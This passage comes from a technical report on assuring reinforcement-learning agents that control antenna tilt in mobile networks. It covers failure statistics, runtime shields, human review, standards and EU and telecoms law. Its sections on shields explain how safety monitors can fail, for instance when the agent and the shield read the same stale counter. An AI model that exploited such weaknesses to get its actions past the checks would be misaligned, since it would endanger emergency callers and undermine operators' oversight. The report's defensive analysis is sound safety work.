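| Sub-claim | Evidence that would support it | What would refute it |
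|---|---|---|
| The rules cover the identified hazards | An analysis that links each way a tilt change could harm users to a rule, checked against past outages | A known kind of harm that no rule forbids |
| The encoding matches the engineers' intent | Short traces with known answers, and an independent second translation of each rule | A trace that engineers consider harmful and the formula accepts |
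| The shield enforces the rules | A proof for the shield's model, and tests that send forbidden steps to the running shield | A forbidden step that reaches an antenna |
| Measurements are timely and correct | Measured delays under heavy load, and comparisons with test phones on the street | Good reported coverage where test phones have no service |
| The fallback is safe and reachable | Test handovers from difficult states that the agent produces, including with a control link down | A handover after which the fallback cannot keep coverage acceptable |
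| Updates do not void earlier evidence | A record of the versions each test covered, and repeated tests after changes | A change that affects decisions but leads to no new tests |

The first sub-claim covers only hazards that somebody has identified. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, use "semantic gap" for a difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification requires. They attribute such gaps partly to environments too complex to describe fully. No test can show that a list of hazards is complete, so some doubt must remain in the case as an accepted risk.

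Encoding errors can survive in careful work. They appear in Ericsson's printed formulas and in those of the vehicle study. Imrie and colleagues number a collision as state 2 and arrival at the goal as state 3, but their printed formulas require a probability of at least 60% for state 2 and at most 10% for state 3. Read literally, the formulas mean the vehicle must crash in most missions and rarely reach its goal. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so the software probably used the correct numbers, but an assurance case would need the formulas that the software actually checked.

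Timing is easier to test. The software in *Taming the Agentic RAN* would not start a run unless the minimum wait between changes was longer than the estimated 7-second control delay. Having software check an assumption in this way is good practice. However, the researchers directly measured only the quarter of a second needed to apply a change. The rest of the estimate came from the agent's 5-second decision cycle and an estimated second for collecting measurements. A different way of applying changes would need new measurements.

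Hawkins and colleagues require engineers to keep checking such assumptions during operation and to plan a response if one fails. In their example, a car designed for daylight hands control to the driver when the light fades. For the tilt agent, "hold" may be an unsafe response to late measurements, because in the earlier example it was unsafe at 9° under low load.

A fallback can also take over too late. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) distinguishes safe states from recoverable ones and describes confusing the two as a common error. From a recoverable state, the fallback can return the system to normal without leaving the safe region. In the earlier tilt example, 10° under low load is safe but not recoverable. Al-Eryani also requires the fallback to have more control authority than the agent it replaces. For tilt, that could mean letting the fallback move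 two degrees per step while the agent moves one.

Updates are a problem because test results apply to the system that engineers tested. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, warn that learning or adapting during operation can invalidate an accepted assurance case. In their example, an aircraft that taxis by camera estimates the probability that it is within two metres of the runway's centre line. They propose using such estimates to intervene during a mission when confidence falls too low, and revising the written argument between missions.

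Some earlier evidence can remain useful after a change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much of it an assessor can keep. In their example, a self-driving car has operated without failure in winter, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then count for as much as about 120 summer ones. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the winter record raises the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 from 84% to 90%. More winter data would add little, because the assessor would still be unsure whether summer is more dangerous. The car's software stays the same throughout, and the researchers leave software updates for future work, so an operator that retrains a tilt agent can't assume that its earlier evidence counts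 for even this much.

### How much clean running can prove

Suppose each decision has the same probability $p$ of causing harm, independently of the others. The probability of $n$ decisions without harm is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Engineers therefore need about 3 million decisions without harm to support a limit of one harmful decision in a million. An agent that decides every half second makes that many in about 17 days. The tilt agent in 21 cells would need just over four years. One harmful decision would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million.

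The Málaga trial shows how far live evidence is from this. Eight rounds on 127 cells give at most 1,016 decisions, so even if none caused harm, the upper bound on the rate of harmful decisions would be about 0.3%. At that rate, an agent in 21 cells could make about six harmful changes a day.

These calculations assume independent decisions, but a tilt agent's decisions are related. Neighbouring cells share weather and crowds, and an antenna left at a bad angle can cause harm at one decision after another. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) explain that one general reason software failures cluster is that operating conditions can enter a region where the software fails and stay there for some time.

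In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), the same researchers use a model with two quantities. The average failure rate is $x$, and $\lambda$ is the probability that one failure follows another. The probability of a clean record is then

$$\Pr(\text{no failure in } n) = (1-x)\left(1 - \frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}.$$

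Suppose an agent causes harm in one decision in 10,000. If its decisions are independent, it has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 of them without causing harm. If $\lambda$ is 0.99, harmful decisions come in runs of 100 on average, and the chance of a clean record rises to 97%. A clean record, which would be good evidence of a lower failure rate if decisions were independent, is then almost worthless. If $\lambda$ is 1, the chance is 99.99% however many tests engineers run.

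A long run of tests without failures can even reduce confidence in a system. If an assessor allows any possibility that successes cluster, the most cautious estimate of confidence rises at first but eventually falls towards zero as successful tests accumulate. Salako and Zhao explain that the tests may have been too easy, or the software checking the results may have missed failures. Optus's ordinary measurements would have shown no problem while emergency calls were failing.

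Rare events make the problem worse. The 17 days of half-second decisions contain only 17 daily traffic cycles and perhaps no failure of a neighbouring cell. If ten such failures occur and the agent handles them all safely, the 95% upper bound on its rate of unsafe responses in those conditions is still 26%. Engineers can simulate many more cell failures, but the bound then applies only to the simulated network. Proofs about the policy can cover whole ranges of inputs, but not how the network responds.

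### Assuring the shield instead of the agent

A shield can reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose engineers show that the agent proposes a harmful step at most once in 1,000 decisions, and that the shield misses at most one harmful step in 1,000. If the two kinds of error are independent, harm reaches the network at most once in a million decisions. Each part then needs about 3,000 independent, error-free trials instead of 3 million. Each bound has 95% confidence, so the combined confidence is at least 90%. The shield can also be tested quickly, because engineers can send it harmful proposals on a test system without waiting for the agent to make them.

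*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) notes that safety monitors are common in aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, and recommends them to reduce the assurance needed from learned parts. Al-Eryani makes the strongest version of this argument, in which engineers verify only the fallback and the switching condition, which are small and deterministic, and never the learned policy. He considers this nearly the only workable approach for control loops that leave no time to explain a decision. It also avoids the need to verify the neural-network policies in xApps directly. According to Lu and colleagues, methods for doing so are less developed than those for simplified models.

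*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adds that tests and proofs before deployment cannot cover every condition a system will meet, so enforcement during operation has to handle some of the conditions they miss.

The objection is that safety then depends entirely on the shield's model, rules and sensors. A small program is easy to verify, but the facts it relies on may not be. Al-Eryani points out that guarantees for such designs usually assume that the monitor knows the true state, or that its errors are random and follow a known pattern. In a radio network, many measurements come from phones. A phone that has lost service can't report the loss until it reconnects, so a coverage hole can block the measurements that would reveal it.

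The calculation above is also wrong if the agent and the shield tend to fail at the same time. Suppose one tenth of the agent's harmful proposals happen because a coverage counter is out of date, and the shield reads the same counter. The shield then fails to block those proposals, and a harmful action reaches the network about once in 10,000 decisions, 100 times the calculated rate. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) therefore recommends that protective layers use partly independent evidence. A tilt shield might use reports from test phones or a separate record of failed neighbours.

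Engineers need detailed logs to find out how often a shield makes each kind of error. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a comparable checker in a self-driving car, which either allows a planned movement or intervenes. Its invented example log has 50,000 decisions, with two needless interventions and two missed ones. A coarser log might record only that there were four errors. For a tilt shield, a needless block wastes some capacity, whereas a miss can cut off callers, so an assessor needs to know how many of each occurred. Salako and Muhammad show that coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use it cautiously.

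Successful interventions are also hard to recognise. If the shield blocks a downtilt and coverage stays good, the downtilt might have been harmless anyway. To find out, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the block, usually in a simulator. Evidence about the shield therefore depends partly on the same digital twin as evidence about the agent.

The agent therefore still needs some testing. If a shield missed one in 1,000 harmful steps, it would let through 100 times as many from an agent that proposed a harmful step once in ten decisions as from one that did so once in 1,000. Engineers can relax the requirements on the agent only as far as their evidence about the shield allows, and that evidence has to cover the kinds of harmful step this agent proposes.

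### What human approval adds

The value of an engineer's approval as an independent check depends on how much time and information the engineer has. If 21 tilt agents each make a proposal every 15 minutes, one engineer has about 43 seconds for each proposal. With 127 cells, that falls to about 7 seconds. An xApp that acts within a second leaves no time for review. Rueß and Burton similarly argue that people react too slowly to serve as a fallback for emergency braking.

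In 43 seconds, an engineer can check that a step is within range, that nobody is repairing the neighbouring site and that no stadium event is about to start. These checks are useful, especially if the agent lacks the information. Predicting which streets will lose coverage in the next busy hour is much harder, and if the engineer relies on the agent's forecast, approval adds little independent evidence.

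Hawkins and colleagues advise engineers to account for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, when they assign safety duties to people. They also describe a hospital trial in which software suggests diagnoses of eye disease for six months while clinicians make the decisions. Clinicians can examine the same scan and reach their own diagnosis, but network engineers have no equivalent of the scan, because the effect of an antenna tilt change appears only after someone makes it.

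If a reviewer approves 10,000 of an agent's proposals and rejects none, the agent may be excellent or the reviewer may be inattentive. Engineers could find out which by adding known harmful proposals to the queue and blocking them from reaching the network. If reviewers caught all of 60 such proposals, the 95% upper bound on their miss rate would be about 5%, provided the planted proposals resembled real harmful ones and the reviewers were no more alert than usual. There seem to be no published measurements of this miss rate for network engineers.

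Reviewing rules in advance, as suggested earlier for xApps, gives people more time to examine them. A team can spend a week testing a coverage limit on past outages and discussing exceptions before the shield applies it thousands of times a day. That review supports the sub-claims about hazards and encoding.

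## Certification, standards and law

An operator has more reason to gather evidence about an agent if someone outside the company can ask for it. The operator can in turn require evidence from a supplier by contract. However, most outside demands concern the operator's procedures or the service its customers receive, rather than the behaviour of an individual agent.

| Who asks | Basis | What they ask for | From when |
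|---|---|---|---|
| An operator buying an agent | Contract | Whatever the two companies agree | Now |
| TM Forum | Voluntary certification | Evidence of policies, staffing, processes and technical controls | Announced October 2026 |
| Authorities enforcing the EU AI Act | Law, if the agent is "high-risk" | Risk management, documentation, logs and human oversight | December 2027 |
| Telecoms regulators | Resilience and emergency-call law | A working service, and reports when it fails | Now |

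### TM Forum's certificate

TM Forum developed its Trustworthy AI Governance Certification with Accenture. ServiceNow and Amazon Web Services support it, and ten operators are founding participants. According to TelecomTV's *What's up with… TM Forum, Etisalat, telco capex* (2026), the benchmark covers an organisation's maturity, the readiness of its workforce and its accountability for operations, and includes validation of "AI trust levels".

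The requirements are grouped into policy, people, process and platform controls. TelecomTV reports that operators have to produce evidence of how they carry out each control and how well it works. TM Forum's Guy Lupo says that keeping logs may not be enough, because an operator must be able to reconstruct a decision. For an agent that adjusts antenna tilt, that could mean showing which measurements it used, which version of the policy was running, and whether it had permission to move the antenna. Such a record would help engineers find the change to reverse, but a complete record does not mean that the agent avoided harm, such as cutting off service to a street.

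The certificate seems to assess mainly how a company manages its AI. Telecompaper's *TM Forum to offer AI trust certification in partnership with Accenture* describes the subject as governance and trust procedures. Platform controls could provide some evidence about an agent's behaviour, for example from a test in which a shield has to block a forbidden change in antenna tilt. Whether an assessor requires such a test matters, because a company can have good procedures and still have an agent that nobody has tested next to a failed cell.

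A TM Forum hackathon in Dallas in October came closer to testing behaviour. More than 200 developers built controls for a simulated autonomous network, and the winning team showed how to stop operations at preset limits and pass the decision to a person. The event involved more than 35,000 supervised calls to AI models, but that number doesn't measure safety without a count of harmful actions and how many the controls missed.

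TM Forum is preparing another certificate, for how companies operate AI models. Its subjects include the model's lifecycle, monitoring and security, as well as cost and charging by the token, the unit of text that language models process (TM Forum, 2026). The charging rules have little to do with a tilt agent, but the lifecycle controls could apply to one.

Validation of autonomy levels is separate. Only evaluators trained by TM Forum can submit autonomy-level assessments, according to Fierce Network's *TM Forum launches first industry validation for autonomous network progress*. TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026) reports that Level 4 validations rose in a year from 15 at six operators to 53 at 20 operators. A customer or regulator who sees "Level 4" on a certificate could easily mistake it for a safety rating.

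### What the trust survey measured

TM Forum's figures of 72% and 14% come from a survey of 130 AI decision-makers at 130 operators. Newman reports the findings more precisely in *Why trust and assurance are key to AI success*. Of those surveyed, 72% (about 94) were confident that their AI was trustworthy, while 14% of all operators (about 18) could produce evidence that outsiders could review.

TM Forum's press release (2026) shortens this to "only 14% can prove it", which is a stronger claim. An operator that keeps careful test records but won't show them to outsiders would be counted among the other 86%. Even so, Newman writes that most operators cannot demonstrate, to themselves or others, that their AI meets their own rules.

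The 14% has a margin of error of about six percentage points if the 130 respondents were a random sample. The gap between the two figures is much too large to be due to chance. A bigger limitation is that the question covered an operator's AI in general, so the answers are weak evidence about agents that control antennas. TM Forum also has an interest in the result, because it announced its certificate less than four months later.

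Operators had written rules for AI but often lacked the means to check compliance. The data did not support the researchers' expectation that operators were deploying AI faster than they could govern it. IBM's Rakhee Chachra said regulation was associated with a stronger approach to AI risk. Regulation may have caused this, or strict regulators may oversee larger operators with more specialist staff.

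### Standards for learned models

Telecoms standards mostly give operators tools for managing a model and leave operators to decide when it is safe. 3GPP's specification TS 28.105 covers training a model, testing it, trying it in an emulated network, loading it into the live network and running it there. It defines how a management system can request training, read test results, monitor performance and deactivate a model. The operator must choose the performance level at which to deactivate the model.

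The O-RAN Alliance's AI workflow requires engineers to train and test a model before they deploy it, and recommends some offline training even for RL agents that will continue learning in the network. This rules out letting an untrained agent explore tilt settings on a live antenna. The workflow doesn't specify how much testing is needed or what rate of harm is acceptable.

O-RAN's near-real-time controller also includes a function for resolving conflicts between xApps. Of the mechanisms in these standards, this comes closest to checking an action before it takes effect. But a single xApp can tilt an antenna too far without conflicting with any other xApp.

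In 2025 ETSI, a European standards organisation, published TS 104 223, a set of security requirements for AI systems. The requirements cover the stages from design to the disposal of models and data, and include logging and monitoring. Their main purpose is to protect AI from attackers, such as those who tamper with training data, rather than to prevent harm an agent can cause without being attacked, such as a coverage hole.

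None of these documents requires a shield that blocks harmful actions. A supplier could follow all of them and deliver an agent whose only protection is an off switch, which an engineer would use after the damage had started.

### When the EU AI Act would apply

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. Public communications networks are part of that infrastructure, so whether an agent is high-risk depends on the meaning of "safety component".

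A component meets the definition if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure endangers people's health and safety or property. The 2026 amendment keeps both criteria and adds a clarification, according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describe the concept as crucial to classification and state that it should be targeted.

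An older recital, from the original Act, describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect it, or people, but that it does not need in order to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres. Applied to antenna tilt, these tests give awkward results:

| Component | Would it be a high-risk safety component? |
|---|---|
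| An agent that tilts antennas to raise throughput | Arguable. Its failure could cut off emergency callers, but its purpose is performance |
| A learned predictor that blocks steps likely to lose coverage | Probably, because its purpose is to protect service that callers depend on |
| A shield that applies rules written entirely by engineers | Probably not. It has a safety function, but the Act's recitals exclude such software from the meaning of "AI system" |

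On this reading, an operator that adds a learned safety check could take on more legal duties than one that runs the agent without it. A regulator could avoid this result by giving more weight to the danger if an agent fails. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the European Commission's draft guidance already takes a similar approach to regulated products, where a realistic failure can make an AI system high-risk whatever its stated purpose. Infrastructure is a separate category, so an operator can't assume the same approach will apply.

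The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They apply to AI embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

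If an operator puts an agent into service before the deadline, the Act's high-risk duties generally apply only once the agent's design changes significantly. An agent installed in 2027 could therefore be exempt from these duties for years, and the operator would have to judge whether retraining it with a new reward counts as a significant change.

When the duties do apply, the "provider", meaning the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, has to:

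- identify risks throughout the system's life, remove or reduce them through design where technically feasible, and control the rest;
- document how the system works and how it performed in tests;
- make the system log events automatically;
- design it so that people can oversee and stop it;
- achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and security.

The duty to reduce risks comes closest to a legal requirement for a shield, since a provider that left out a feasible one would have to explain why. But for this category the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside certifier. If the provider describes planned changes to a learning system in the first assessment, those changes don't need a new one. An RL developer might try to cover all future learning this way, but a promise of continued improvement would give an authority no information about the agent's future actions.

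The operator using the system (the "deployer") must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee it. If a high-risk system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the provider must report it within two days of learning of it.

### Duties that apply to any decision

Telecoms law already protects the services that an agent could disrupt. Its main duties apply whether an engineer, a fixed rule or a neural network made the decision.

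| Jurisdiction | Keeping networks running | Emergency calls |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The NIS2 Directive requires risk management, and an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident | The Electronic Communications Code requires voice providers to take all necessary measures for uninterrupted access |
| UK | The Communications Act requires providers to identify and reduce risks to a network's availability and performance | Ofcom's General Condition A3 requires all necessary measures for uninterrupted access |
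| US | The FCC requires reports of large outages, and cooperation between wireless carriers in disasters | Wireless carriers must transmit all 911 calls, including those from phones without a valid subscription |
| Japan | The Telecommunications Business Act requires carriers to keep equipment to technical standards and appoint qualified chief engineers | Carriers must report a failure of voice services that carry emergency calls if it lasts an hour and affects 30,000 users |

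The Japanese reporting threshold, like the American ones discussed earlier, would make a poor safety limit for an agent. The European and British wording is more useful for writing an assurance case, because "all necessary measures" concerns what the operator did before the failure. Ofcom fined BT £17.5 million in 2024 after a fault in its emergency-call system, largely because the company was poorly prepared to respond. An operator whose agent blocked emergency calls could expect questions about its tests, alarms and fallback.

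These laws do not set an acceptable rate of harm per million decisions or prescribe a method for testing an RL agent. They give operators a strong reason to collect evidence, but a regulator might not examine it until after people have lost service.

### Whether proof should come before autonomy

Lupo wants operators to have evidence of assurance before they hand over control, and told TelecomTV that autonomy without it is too risky for the industry. In September, TM Forum urged operators to limit agents' authority and verify their actions, according to *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents* (Daws, 2026).

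Other organisations put more emphasis on gradual adoption. Computer Weekly's *AI-driven operating model key to cloud-native, autonomous networks* reports that the Next Generation Mobile Networks Alliance, whose members include operators and suppliers, describes five levels of AI adoption and a phased move towards autonomy. Telenor's Terje Jensen argues that operators should revise their plans as they learn about new AI models and their risks. He was speaking about security, but his reasoning also favours adapting a deployment over waiting for complete proof.

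The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, describes trust in its specification as a decision shaped by past experience and predictions about the future (ITU, 2025). The "trustor" is whoever has the authority to let a network govern itself. For an agent that adjusts antenna tilt, this would be the operator, so the people whose calls depend on the decision would have no part in making it.

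The two positions are closer than they sound. Lupo also told Newman that more autonomy requires more "substantial operational evidence", which an agent can produce only by operating. The two sides disagree about how much harm people should risk while the evidence accumulates. Supporters of gradual deployment can point out that simulators omit things and that records of an old controller contain few of the actions a new agent would take. Opponents can reply that rare failures could hurt people in any trial large enough to reveal them.

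The AI Act has a procedure for some of these trials. Before putting certain high-risk systems on the market, a provider may test them in real conditions for up to six months, extendable by another six. An authority must approve the plan, participants must give informed consent, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

A year of testing the tilt agent in 21 cells would produce about 736,000 decisions. If none caused harm and the decisions were independent, the 95% upper bound would be about four harmful decisions in a million, which is too high to support the one-in-a-million claim in the earlier example. It would also be impractical to ask everyone who walks through a cell for consent, and it is unclear whether all of them would count as participants.

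The condition about reversing decisions gives enough protection when an agent tilts an antenna by one degree in an area where neighbouring cells overlap. If an action might remove the last route for emergency calls, reversing it would come too late, so a mechanism that blocks the action must be working before the trial starts.

### Who answers for harm

A single control decision can involve several companies. TelecomTV's *What's up with… Verizon, Deutsche Telekom, ETSI* reports that Verizon is installing Ericsson's automation platform across the United States and plans to run its own rApps alongside Ericsson's. Ericsson says more than 100 members of its programme have developed rApps for the platform. If a third party's rApp switched off the wrong cell, the fault could lie in the app, the platform that passed on its command, or the limits the operator set.

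The operator answers to the telecoms regulator even when a supplier is at fault, as in the Optus case. It can try to recover its losses from the supplier, but how much it recovers depends on their contract. Under NIS2, a European operator's managers must approve and oversee its security measures, and can be held liable for infringements.

The AI Act divides responsibility between provider and deployer, and a network operator can be both. The operator is the provider if it develops an agent and puts it into service under its own name. It can also become the provider by substantially modifying another company's high-risk system, so an operator that retrains a supplier's agent on its own network may take over the supplier's duties.

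Other laws govern compensation for injured people. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective agent can claim against its manufacturer without proving negligence, even if they never bought anything from that company. The claim can cover death, injury and some damage to property, but not purely financial losses such as a shop's missed sales. A proposed companion law on fault-based claims involving AI will not cover these losses, because the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

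In the UK, somebody harmed by a breach of the network-security duties can sue the provider only with Ofcom's consent. In the United States, federal law protects wireless carriers from liability over 911 calls at least as much as a state protects local telephone companies, so a caller may find it hard to win damages even after the FCC has found the carrier at fault.

A caller may find it harder to prove what caused the harm than to name a defendant. The caller would have to show that the agent was defective and that the missed call made the injury worse, but the companies hold the logs. Under the EU directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to do so. This gives suppliers a financial reason to keep records of which action the agent proposed, what the shield did with it and which setting reached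 the antenna.
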